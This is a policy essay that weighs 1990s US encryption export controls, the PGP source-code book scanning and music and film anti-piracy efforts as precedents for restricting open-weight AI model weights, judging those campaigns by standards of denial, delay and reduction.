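# Encryption export controls and anti-piracy enforcement as precedents for controlling open-weight AI models

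## What is being compared: model weights, encryption software and copied films and music

Once an AI company publishes a model for anyone to download, it cannot take the model back. Governments have begun to ask whether they can still limit who gets such models, and opponents of limits often cite two precedents. In the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption software from leaving the country, and from the late 1990s record companies and film studios tried to stop people from copying music and films over the internet. The software, songs and films spread anyway, and many engineers conclude that a published AI model will too. That conclusion needs testing, because the files differ in kind and because there may have been large differences in who got copies and when.

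### Weights, source code and object code

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a programming language that other programmers can read, correct and extend. Before a computer can run it, another program usually translates it into object code, a machine-readable form that few people can understand. A company that sells a word processor normally ships the object code and keeps the source code private.

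An AI model such as a chatbot has source code too, but its abilities come from numbers called weights. Developers first write a training program, which starts with billions of arbitrary numbers and uses them in a fixed series of calculations on text. The output is typically a guess at the next word. The program compares the guess with the actual next word, then adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next guess. After a great many repetitions, the numbers settle into values that give good guesses, and these values are the weights. A second, much shorter program loads the weights and does the same calculations on whatever a user types. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a European policy report on open-weight models, describes weights as capturing what a model has learned. Someone with the weights and the shorter program has the model, while both programs without the weights produce only gibberish.

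Weights resemble object code in that people cannot read them. A commenter in the forum thread *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1* likened weights released without their training data to old freeware distributed only as object code, which was free but which users could not inspect. Unlike object code, weights have no human-readable source from which they can be regenerated in a few minutes, so reproducing them requires training the model again. Weights are also easier to alter than object code, because a user can change a model's behavior by training it further on new examples, without understanding any individual number in it.

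An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and put the weights online on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Before 27 July, Moonshot could still have decided not to release them.

The alternative is a hosted model, where the company keeps the weights on its own servers and users send questions and receive answers over the internet. According to an article at Tech Policy Press, the weights of the big American hosted models never leave US territory, and only access crosses the border. A host can read the questions, refuse some of them and close accounts. It can also switch the model off, as the American company Anthropic did worldwide with two of its models in June 2026, after the US Commerce Department demanded a licence for any foreigner's access. Moonshot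 cannot switch off the copies of K3 that other people hold. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds that users can often remove a downloaded model's guardrails, the safeguards meant to stop it from helping with, say, hacking or a biological weapon.

Companies that favour open weights accept much of this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against premature restrictions, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories. The developer also does not see what people do with a copy on their own machines, and so cannot notice an attacker. Alex Gladstein, in Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, values this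 privacy because it lets a dissident plan a protest without any company or government reading the questions.

### The two earlier campaigns

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. Encryption was almost entirely a military subject until the 1970s, when academic researchers began to publish their own methods. By the early 1990s an ordinary computer could run strong encryption. Businesses wanted it to protect electronic commerce, but it threatened to deprive intelligence agencies of the foreign messages they intercepted and police of the telephone calls they tapped. The US government responded with export controls, which Cremean (2026) defines as federal rules that restrict the movement of goods, technology, information and the like across borders. According to the software-security company Corgea, the government listed strong encryption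 as a munition, alongside fighter jets and missiles, so a firm needed an arms-export licence to ship it overseas. Americans could still use any encryption they liked at home. The best-known clash was over PGP, a free email-encryption program. Its author, Phil Zimmermann, spent three years under criminal investigation after the program spread over the internet. The government relaxed most of the rules in January 2000.

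Private companies drove the second campaign. By the late 1990s a home computer could compress a song into a file small enough to send over a telephone line, and digital files could be copied repeatedly without losing quality. Record companies and film studios feared that free copies would replace sales. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, whose anti-circumvention rule bans tools for breaking copy protection. The studios soon used it against DeCSS, a small program that unscrambled DVDs. Record companies sued Napster, a song-swapping service, in 1999, and from 2003 they sued thousands of individual users.

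Encryption export controls and anti-piracy enforcement had different goals. An intelligence agency is worse off whenever even one hostile government adopts encryption the agency cannot break, while a record company can tolerate widespread copying as long as enough people keep paying for music.

### The comparison, and the case against it

In January 2025, the security engineer Alec Muffett made the comparison bluntly in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* (Muffett, 2025). He was answering a report that urged AI companies to guard their weights against theft, for instance by keeping fewer copies and giving fewer employees access. He considered this sound advice for a corporate strategy document but useless for weights, because older engineers had already seen such efforts fail with Unix source code, cryptography, and "ripped" music and films.

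Muffett gives nearly all the space to Unix, an advanced operating system that belonged to the telephone company AT&T. Universities needed its source code for research, so AT&T supplied it under severe legal restrictions, but people largely ignored them and passed copies from hand to hand. Around 1995 Linux, an operating system with openly published source code, became a credible replacement, and most commercial versions of Unix later died out or became niche products. Muffett sees AI following the same course faster, with less than two years between the first public leak of a big company's model and hobbyists running a 671-billion-weight model on $1,500 computers.

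Muffett's Unix example supports a narrower claim than the one people usually draw from it. By his dates, the restrictions on Unix lasted about twenty years and became pointless only when a substitute appeared, even though leaked copies had circulated for most of that time. The example is therefore better evidence about whether somebody else will build an equivalent model than about whether anyone can suppress copies of an existing one. The essay gives no account of what happened with encryption and copied media, where suppressing copies was the issue.

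After the order to Anthropic in June 2026, commentators repeatedly drew a parallel with encryption controls. "We already ran this experiment," wrote Corgea. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Katie Moussouris joked about making T-shirts with the words "this shirt is a munition", a reference to 1990s activists who printed a few lines of encryption code on theirs. She also argued that American export controls cannot reach foreign and open-weight systems, many of which would match the restricted models within months. The EFF, a digital-rights group that challenged the encryption rules in court, draws the same parallel to argue that such controls restrict speech. That argument needs separate evidence, because whether a control works does not settle whether it is lawful.

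Model weights, however, are large and expensive to run. At one byte per weight, a model of 671 billion weights would fill about 140 ordinary DVDs. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, which defends open models, gives a rough estimate that a model of eight trillion weights would need about a hundred high-end AI chips, at about $10,000 a day. Far fewer people can afford that than can download a file. Making a model costs even more, whereas one programmer could write the encryption program PGP. Having a model's weights also does not give someone the ability to make the next model. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* presents this as somewhat reassuring, because people with the weights can use a model but cannot improve on it as a leading AI company could.

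The cost of running an open-weight model is less of an obstacle than it first appears, because people can pay a hosting provider to run it for them. In an interview, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said that nobody could run the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 on normal hardware at home, but that a number of hosting providers would run it very cheaply, some of them in American data centres (Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). However, this puts a company between the user and the model, and governments can give orders to companies.

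### From making to running

A downloaded model is useful to someone only after five steps: somebody makes it, somebody (usually the maker but possibly a thief) releases it for the first time, other people copy it, the user finds a copy, and the user runs it. Encryption programs and pirated films go through the same steps, and each tool used in encryption export control and anti-piracy enforcement was an attempt to block one of them.

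Few organisations make and first release models, so a control at either stage affects everyone who might later copy or use them. A government can restrict the chips that training requires, or require a licence before publication. A developer can guard against theft. Brundage writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that this is very hard against a sophisticated state but sometimes worth the effort, and that weights are a good thing to focus on protecting. These controls are limited because other developers can make models too. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China's progress, and would send the rest of the world to Chinese models.

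Copying is the controller's worst problem. Anyone who downloads a file can put up a mirror, a further copy that stays online if the original is removed. The controller must find nearly all the mirrors, while people who want the file need only one. The AI reporter Tony Peng says that published weights "are shared globally in minutes". MacCarthy (2026) quotes him in order to disagree in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

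MacCarthy does not really dispute the minutes, and replies instead to the last two links. People who want a banned model, MacCarthy argues, would have to download it from a platform such as Hugging Face, a large download site for models, or run it on the servers of a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban can reach all of these. Any remaining copies would circulate underground, and ordinary companies would want them about as little as they want other goods on the dark web. This seems right about ordinary companies but is less convincing about a capable attacker, who can keep a copy downloaded before the ban or use a foreign host. MacCarthy accepts that facilities and users outside US jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem, and that fixing it would take cooperation with China. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*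 (Khawam, 2026) likewise holds that controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

### Denial, delay and reduction

People who call a control a failure may be applying any of three standards. The strictest is denial, which means that even a determined person cannot get a usable copy, as when someone burns the only copy of a letter.

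Delay means that copies arrive later than they otherwise would. For example, a school locks an exam paper in a safe until the morning of the exam so that pupils can't see it beforehand. The lock serves that purpose even if every pupil has a copy by the afternoon.

Reduction means fewer ordinary people use the restricted item. Age checks on cigarettes do not stop a fifteen-year-old who is determined to smoke, but they can lower the number of fifteen-year-olds who smoke.

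The value of reduction and delay depends on the harm. If one person with a model could start an epidemic, reduction helps little, and delay helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare. Delay is more useful against hacking, because defenders can use the time to repair flaws. They already get some delay without a ban. According to Hedlin, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. For harms that grow with the number of casual users, such as fake sexual images of real people, reduction may be most of what a government needs, as it was for the record companies.

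Peng and MacCarthy disagree less than they seem to once their claims are sorted this way. Peng says that a US ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", and so predicts reduction without denial. MacCarthy expects much the same effect on lawful users but counts it in the ban's favour. They disagree about how hard it would be for the determined few to get a copy. The encryption rules and the copyright suits can provide evidence on that if each episode is measured against all three standards, because a campaign that never came close to denial may still have caused years of delay or kept most people away.

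## Requiring a licence before export: the encryption rules of the 1990s

The American government tried to limit the spread of encryption almost entirely by requiring companies and programmers to get permission before they first released a program abroad. It made little effort to track down copies afterwards. The fullest account from the time is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), written by a committee drawn from law, intelligence and computer science. The committee heard from officials and companies, some of which spoke only in confidence because they feared harming their next licence application.

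### Asking for a licence

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled encryption exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), its rules for exporting weapons. The rules covered any software that could keep information secret. A company that wanted to sell such software abroad usually began by talking informally with the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications. The NSA advised the State Department on the security risk of each export. These talks could take a long time because the company and the NSA often had to negotiate changes to the product.

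The company then asked the State Department which of two lists the product belonged on. If the encryption was weak enough, the department moved the product to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses, and the company could sell it abroad without seeking approval for each sale. Otherwise the product stayed on the munitions list, and the company needed a licence naming the foreign recipient and the permitted uses. It also had to bind the buyer by contract to keep to those uses. From 1983 one licence could cover many customers if the company sold through a foreign distributor, and from 1994 the company could ship to them directly. The State Department could take as long as it liked to decide. It did not have to give its reasons, which were sometimes classified, and no court could review a refusal.

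There were exceptions. Software used only for banking transactions could have encryption of any strength, and American companies could usually get a licence to use strong encryption at their own foreign offices, though the wait could be long. One company told the National Research Council that it was still waiting for such a licence after more than a year, even though its government contacts had promised that approval would be a formality. The State Department could also hold up an export after the NSA had consented to it. When an American bank wanted encryption for a branch in China, the department delayed the export over China's human-rights record, and the contract went to a Swiss firm.

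### Why the number of bits mattered

The rules distinguished weak encryption from strong mostly by key length. A key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits, and someone without it can always try every possible string until the message becomes readable. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings to try. From 1992, mass-market software could move to the Commerce list if it used one of two approved ciphers with a 40-bit key.

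A 40-bit key has 2 to the power of 40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A machine that tests a million keys a second can try them all in just under 13 days, and on average it finds the right key in half that time. A 128-bit key has 88 more bits, so the search takes about 300 million billion billion times as long. Even a billion such machines would need hundreds of thousands of times the age of the universe to try every key.

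| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a million a second | When US companies could generally sell it to foreign customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 1992 |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | about 2,300 years | 1997 with conditions, end of 1998 without them |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^25 years | January 2000 |

The committee looked for an analysis behind the 40-bit limit, found none, and suspected a political compromise. Keys of that length were soon broken. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, took up a public challenge to read an order, with a fictitious name and address, that had been sent to Netscape, then a leading maker of web browsers, in the browser's "secure" mode. Doligez used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers at three institutions, and found the key in eight days after trying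 slightly more than half of the possibilities. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with a single $83,000 graphics computer, also in eight days.

These results undercut the idea that encryption could be strong enough to protect customers from thieves but weak enough for the NSA to read. By 1996 a student with access to a good machine could decrypt what the exportable browser had encrypted. The NSA, with far more computers, could presumably do so much faster, although it did not publish its capabilities.

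### The move to the Commerce Department

In November 1996 President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved non-military encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The change took effect on 30 December. The EAR are generally milder than the ITAR, but the rule that carried out the order, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), excluded encryption from several of the provisions that make the EAR milder.

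Normally an exporter can argue that a control is pointless because foreigners already sell the same thing. The executive order let the government disregard this argument for encryption. It stated that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that nobody could debate the availability of those products in public or in court without exposing classified information.

The published exclusion leaves most publicly available software outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Software counts as published once anyone can get it free or for the cost of copying. Encryption software transferred from the munitions list remained controlled even when published, so a programmer who gave a program away needed an export licence just as a company selling it did. Source code printed in a book was exempt, and activists used this gap. The Bureau of Export Administration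 justified treating encryption software differently by saying that it controlled the software for what it does on a computer, regardless of any ideas the code might also convey.

The rule also settled what "export" meant on the internet. Earlier, the National Research Council had looked for a formal document on whether the export occurred when someone in America posted a file or when someone abroad downloaded it, but found none. The closest thing was a 1994 letter in which the State Department suggested that a poster might stay within the law by keeping the program in a folder whose name changed every few minutes and publishing the current name beside a notice limiting the program to American and Canadian use. Under the new rule, putting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach was an export. To avoid needing a licence, the poster had to check that each requesting computer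 had an American address, warn the user about the export rules and obtain an acknowledgement.

Officials had 90 days either to decide a licence application or to refer it to the President, according to *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in a mathematician's challenge to the rules. No time limit applied after a referral, and the courts could not review the final decision.

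The government also allowed companies to export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. Each company had to submit a business plan, and the permission lapsed unless the bureau renewed it every six months. The government was thus using licences to influence how companies designed their products as well as what they shipped. The National Research Council's committee had already identified such influence as one of the licensing system's two main purposes, along with delaying the spread of strong encryption.

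### What companies did about it

Although the export rules did not apply within the United States, they weakened the encryption that Americans used. Software companies made about half of their sales abroad. Writing two versions of a program was fairly cheap, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting both was expensive, so many companies settled on one version that would pass the export review.

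Netscape sold a boxed edition of its browser with 128-bit encryption to Americans and Canadians, and let anyone download an edition limited to exportable strength. Far more Americans used the weaker edition because downloading was so much easier. Microsoft shipped its Windows NT 4 operating system worldwide with a 40-bit encryption component. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected that many would not bother.

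Some companies went further than the rules required, in ways that don't appear in the licensing statistics. One removed all cryptography from a product, including the functions for checking a user's identity, which it could have exported freely. The makers of another product, which customers could assemble from parts, found no workable way to sell it with strong encryption, because a foreign customer might replace a weak part with a strong one. Small firms without lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out.

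Officials told the committee that they approved nearly all applications. Companies replied that they did not apply when informal talks had gone badly. Later figures also leave out applications that were never made. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) counts 1,749 encryption applications processed in the 1999 fiscal year. The government approved 1,517, returned 212 without a decision and denied 20. A denial rate of about 1 per cent could mean that the control hardly mattered. It could equally mean that companies understood the control so well that they rarely applied for licences they expected to be denied. The testimony to the committee favours the second explanation for the mid-1990s, but the rules were looser by 1999, and that may better explain the low rate that year.

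### Encryption from other countries

Opponents of the controls argued that foreign customers would buy elsewhere. The security company Trusted Information Systems had been counting encryption products since 1993 and by March 1996 had found 1,181 worldwide, including American ones. The National Research Council's committee was only partly persuaded, because the company had a brochure for each product but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products, and the brochures alone revealed serious flaws. One British program accepted a one-character key. But the committee also said it had no reason to think specialised American security products were better on average.

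A more important objection was that most products in the count were specialised tools. Customers mainly wanted encryption built into software they already used, such as browsers, email and office programs, and American companies dominated that market. A January 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign-made general-purpose software with encryption.

Three years later, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) updated the survey at George Washington University in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. They found 805 products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in 29 countries at the end of 1997. Britain had the most, with 139, and Germany had 104. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers that the researchers classed as strong, generally with keys well beyond 56 bits. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against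 the controls, paid for part of the work. The survey did not measure how many people used the products, and some of the growth came from finding products that the earlier search had missed.

Its case studies are better evidence than its totals, because they show foreign firms selling the strong encryption that the American rules had removed from exports. Baltimore Technologies, based in Britain and Ireland, sold a program that protected a 40-bit browser's web traffic with 128-bit encryption instead. The German company Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. In 1998 a presidential advisory committee, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, reported that Brokat had scarcely existed four years earlier and now held half of the European market for internet banking software. It had since branched out into other software for electronic commerce.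 The controls had helped to create a competitor, as critics had predicted, although banks were unusually demanding customers.

### Why the government relented in 2000

The government relaxed the rules in stages. At the end of 1998 it freed 56-bit products for export to nearly all foreign customers, and let companies sell 128-bit products to banks, medical organisations and online merchants in 46 countries. In September 1999 the White House announced a much broader relaxation, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect on 14 January 2000.

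Companies could now export encryption of any key length to private customers after a single technical review. They could normally ship 30 days after requesting the review, even if it was unfinished. Widely sold retail products could go to foreign governments too. Programmers could post publicly available source code without review if they sent the bureau a copy or the web address. The government kept its embargo on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, and still required licences to sell many specialised products to foreign governments. Later in 2000 it dropped that licence requirement for the European Union and eight other countries.

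The first of three competing explanations for the change is commercial pressure at home. The White House presented the new policy partly as a way to open markets to American companies, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the Senate Commerce Committee had approved a bill to loosen the rules in 1999. Neither that bill nor a similar one in the House became law, but if the administration expected to lose a vote, it had a reason to loosen the rules first.

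Foreign supply is the second, and it is hard to separate from commerce, since American companies complained mainly about losing sales to foreign competitors. The January 2000 rule mentions their worry that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries, and says the United States would keep its exporters from falling behind if that happened. The 1996 executive order had already allowed, but not required, the Secretary of Commerce to consider foreign supply when deciding whether to remove a control.

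Litigation is the third explanation. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit held that the licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, and the White House announcement followed four months later. The timing suggests a connection, but the ruling concerned only source code. It gave the government no reason to free the object code in Netscape's browser, which mattered more commercially. The lawsuit could therefore account for the generous treatment of public source code, though even there the Bureau of Export Administration gave a different reason, the growth of open-source software development. Commerce and foreign competition explain the rest of the package better. No internal record cited in these documents shows how much weight officials gave to each factor.

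### Whether the controls failed

People who call the controls a failure usually mean that they didn't keep strong encryption from anyone determined to use it, which is true. Major powers wrote their own, and PGP was circulating abroad soon after its release. The National Research Council guessed in 1996 that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download encryption software from the internet. Some of the governments that American intelligence most wanted to listen to were already using encryption it could not break.

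Senior intelligence officials told the committee that they expected to lose access to foreign messages eventually and wanted only to delay that loss. The committee favoured relaxing the rules, but it concluded that they had helped to delay the spread and use of strong encryption. It reasoned that the rules had clearly held back American exports, that American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and that foreign companies had not yet filled the gap. Some opponents of the rules agreed that they had this effect. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by an international coalition of civil-liberties groups, called export controls "the most powerful obstacle" to the development and free flow of encryption.

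The main reason to doubt that export controls limited foreign use of encryption is that few people anywhere used it in the mid-1990s. Americans could legally use as much as they wanted and mostly used none, which suggests that foreigners might have done the same under any rules. The committee thought that low demand and the controls both played a part, and did not try to estimate how much each contributed. But the comparison with Americans probably understates the effect of the controls, because they also weakened the products sold in America. The FBI, which did not want encryption to spread, told the committee that export controls may well have slowed its sale inside the United States.

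Browser sales give a rough upper limit on how long the rules could have delayed a foreign customer. Netscape was selling Americans 128-bit encryption by February 1996, but an ordinary foreign customer generally could not buy encryption that strong from an American company until January 2000, nearly four years later. For a bank or online shop in one of the 46 favoured countries, the gap was less than three years. The actual delay could be shorter, since a bank could turn to Brokat and an individual could find a pirated copy. Estimates for other export controls are no firmer. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of the Cold War embargo on advanced technology for the Soviet bloc, cites a Pentagon official's view that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years, but gives more weight to the Soviet economy's inability to absorb the technology it did obtain.

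The evidence is strongest that the controls reduced the use of strong encryption. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for much of the 1990s that meant 40-bit keys or no encryption. In 1996 supporters of the controls could point out that much of the world's intercepted traffic was still unencrypted. The committee explained that free downloads had not changed this because they were less convenient than built-in encryption and because corporate buyers wanted a reputable seller who would support the product. It also observed that two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat to national security, but that 20 million might.

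The controls had this effect because a handful of companies supplied most of the world's software and had a great deal to lose by breaking the law. A licence requirement for AI weights would put similar pressure on American companies but not on foreign ones. The encryption rules were in force for several years before foreign developers mattered much, but Chinese companies are already among the leading suppliers of open-weight models.

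Weakening encryption for export also caused later harm that nobody seems to have considered at the time. When a browser connects to a website, they first agree on a cipher that both support. Websites in the 1990s had to accept export-grade ciphers if they wanted to serve foreign visitors, and many still did long after 2000. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw known as FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website then sent a 512-bit key, which several current browsers accepted by mistake. (This kind of key relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number, so it has to be much longer than the keys in the table above to be equally secure. The State Department's old conditions for mass-market software had capped it at 512 bits.) By 2015 anyone could break such a key within a day using about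 $100 of rented computing.

That May, researchers disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing keys. Both attacks exposed people with up-to-date software, many of them Americans, to a weakness that the government had designed for foreigners and stopped requiring fifteen years earlier.

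## Printing the source code: PGP, and whether weights could follow

The export rules constrained Phil Zimmermann, the author of PGP, much less than they constrained software companies, because he gave the program away. In 1991 the US Senate was considering a bill that included a non-binding resolution calling on makers of secure communications equipment to let the government read users' messages. Zimmermann, who missed five mortgage payments while writing PGP, wanted Americans to have strong encryption before Congress could outlaw it.

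On 5 June 1991 Zimmermann sent the first version of PGP to two friends, Allan Hoeltje and Kelly Goen. Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, an internet service for peace activists in many countries. Goen posted it to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, and marked the posting "US only" at Zimmermann's request. Zimmermann (2001) admits in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that the label was only advisory and had little effect, though he had believed it controlled where Usenet sent the file. Volunteers around the world were soon improving the program, and version 2.0 came out in September 1992 in about ten foreign languages.

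The US Customs Service began its three-year investigation only after this. In November 1994 officers stopped Zimmermann at Dulles airport, near Washington, on his way back from a speaking tour. Zimmermann says in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that they questioned him without a lawyer although he repeatedly asked for one. He also thought the press coverage of his case had made PGP more popular, but the investigation frightened people. When Zimmermann thanked his volunteers in print that month, he left out Hal Finney, who had worked on version 2.0, because Finney lived within reach of American prosecutors.

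In January 1996 the prosecutors closed the case without charges and declined to say why. Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), suggested in *News Release* that Zimmermann might not have broken the law. He also suggested that the government might have feared a ruling that posting a program on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Reason's *The Problem With Prohibitions on Electronic Contraband Like 3D-Printed Gun Designs* adds today's usual explanation, that PGP was already everywhere and the effort to contain it had failed. That would be a good reason to stop trying to contain copies, but a weaker one for sparing the person who released them, since a conviction could still have deterred the next programmer. Dubois warned that exporting encryption was still illegal and that anyone who tried it would probably be prosecuted.

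### The book and the disk

By then Zimmermann had found a way to test the rules publicly. The State Department had already allowed the export of one book full of encryption code.

Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* prints the source code of several ciphers in its fifth part. In February 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether the book needed an arms-export licence, and the department answered within three weeks that it did not. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the code from part five. The department classed the disk as a munition and rejected two appeals over the next fifteen months, and Karn sued in September 1995. Karn's web page about the lawsuit, *The Applied Cryptography Case*, is sarcastically subtitled "Only Americans Can Type!", since a foreigner with the book could make the disk by typing in the code.

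In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Richey (1996) ruled for the government. Courts could not review the department's decisions about munitions, so Karn could win only on constitutional grounds. Richey was willing to assume that the First Amendment protected source code, but he found that the government was restricting the disk because it would help foreigners hide their messages, not because of the ideas the code expressed. The government therefore needed only an important purpose and a restriction no broader than that purpose required. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the same code online. Richey replied that the President had decided the spread of encryption was harmful even so, and that a court should not second-guess him.

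Karn also argued that treating the book and the disk differently was irrational. Richey disagreed, partly because Karn had conceded that using the code from the book took more effort and time. The distinction could therefore be lawful even if it only caused delay. No appeals court settled the matter. After control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, the case went back to the trial court, where a new judge agreed in February 1999 to hear evidence (Karn, *The Applied Cryptography Case*, 1999). The relaxed rules of January 2000 lifted the restrictions on Karn's code before the court ruled, and Karn let the case end.

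Zimmermann had noticed the ruling on Schneier's book. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) explains that it would be "politically difficult" for the government to ban the export of something anyone could find in a library. His own book, *PGP: Source Code and Internals*, printed the whole program on more than 900 pages in a scannable typeface.

Robert Prior, the book's editor at the MIT Press, described what happened next in a sworn statement, *Declaration of Robert V. Prior*. The press sent proofs to the State Department in January 1995 and asked it to confirm that the book was exempt. After more than four months without an answer, the press shipped the book on 6 June to its British warehouse and to bookshops in Europe, Israel, Australia and Japan. The same day, an official told Prior informally that the Commerce Department was content but that the National Security Agency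 wanted the book controlled as a munition. The official would not put this in writing. The book sold out two printings, and the government neither approved the export nor tried to stop it.

The exemption for paper was less secure than it looked. In 1996, the Commerce Department kept it but reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan, as the Ninth Circuit later noted.

### Twelve volumes and a thousand hours

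The mathematician Michael Hortmann had students at the University of Bremen scan Zimmermann's book in 1995, though they could have downloaded PGP in minutes. In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann (1995) explains that he would keep the page images and every intermediate file so that nobody could doubt that the code had come from the book and "not from an illegal ftp" (an unlawful download).

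The best-known scan came two years later. In June 1997 Zimmermann's company, PGP Inc., published the source code of version 5.0 in 12 volumes totaling about 6,000 pages. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian privacy activist, and others bought a set and took it to Norway. There they scanned the pages and used optical character recognition software to convert the images to text. The software made mistakes, and one wrong character can stop a program from working or, worse, leave it working with weaker encryption.

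The printers had prepared for this by adding a checksum to each line, a short code calculated from the characters in it. A crude checksum would add up each letter's position in the alphabet. For "cfb", the name of an encryption method, that gives 3 + 6 + 2 = 11. If the scanner reads "cib", a mistake it really made, the total is 14 instead of the printed 11, so a person knows to check that line. The real checksums were more elaborate but served the same purpose.

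Volunteers outside the United States each took 100 pages. They needed no scanner, only a computer that could run the checking software, according to *Re: New PGP signatures* (Green, 1997). One volunteer, writing as Antonomasia, recorded what went wrong in *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (1997). The checksums also covered blank space, but nobody could see on paper how many spaces followed a tab, so a line could look perfect and still fail. The scanner misread some checksums too. Comments, which programmers write for one another and the computer ignores, took up perhaps 30 per cent of the effort.

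About 20 people finished the job over a weekend in August at a hackers' camp in the Netherlands and uploaded the result around 3 a.m. Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008) quotes the project's own count of more than 70 people and more than 1,000 hours of work.

The next version took far less work. Schumacher and Teun Nijssen, of Tilburg University, corrected 5,000 pages of PGP 5.5 by themselves in roughly 100 hours, between Christmas and 5 January. In an account published in *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (Camphausen, 1998), Nijssen credits a scanner that fed pages automatically, clearer type with visible spaces, and a better repair program. The books also contained a binary file, printed as characters that mean nothing to a reader. Nijssen rescanned every page of it that had an error rather than correcting it by eye, which cut the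 number of bad pages from 217 to 30 and then to 6.

### What the books changed

Alec Muffett says in *The PGPi scanning project* that global access to strong cryptography "would not be where it is today" without the project. That seems too strong. Earlier versions of PGP had circulated abroad since 1991, and the Irish Times found version 5.0, presumably exported illegally, on a Dutch server while the volunteers were still scanning. People abroad who only wanted to encrypt their email therefore did not need the books.

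The books mattered more to programmers. PGP Inc. released the source code of version 5.0 only on paper, and one developer complained in June 1997 that he could not do much until people finished scanning it. The export rules delayed him by about two months. Scanning and correcting version 5.5 took under two weeks. The scanned edition also gave foreign users a copy of lawful origin, which would matter to a company's lawyers even if an individual might not care.

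Its larger effect was to make the rules harder to defend. Two people with an office scanner had turned an exempt book into a controlled program over the Christmas holidays, so it was hard to maintain that only the disk was dangerous. The government could have responded by restricting books, and it had said in the Karn litigation that it was reconsidering its policy on printed code, but it never imposed such a restriction.

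### How many pages a model would need

Encryption code can be very short. The cryptographer Adam Back used to end emails with a working version of RSA, a widely used encryption method, in two lines of fewer than 150 characters. Code this short fitted on the activists' T-shirts. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, a reply to a legal article with the same title, Muffett predicted that people would also print model weights on T-shirts by 2026.

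Suppose each weight takes up 4 bits, a common way of shrinking a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Four bits have 16 possible values, so each weight can be printed as one hexadecimal character (0 to 9 or a to f). A densely printed page holds about 5,000 characters, or 2.5 kilobytes of weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes and would fill 200 million pages. A small model with 7 billion weights takes up 3.5 gigabytes and would fill 1.4 million pages.

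| What is printed | Pages | Height of the stack, printed on both sides | Scanning time at Nijssen's 30 seconds a page, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP 5.0 source code | 6,000 | 30 centimetres | 2 days |
| Model with 7 billion weights | 1.4 million | 70 metres | 16 months |
| Model with a trillion weights | 200 million | 10 kilometres | 190 years |

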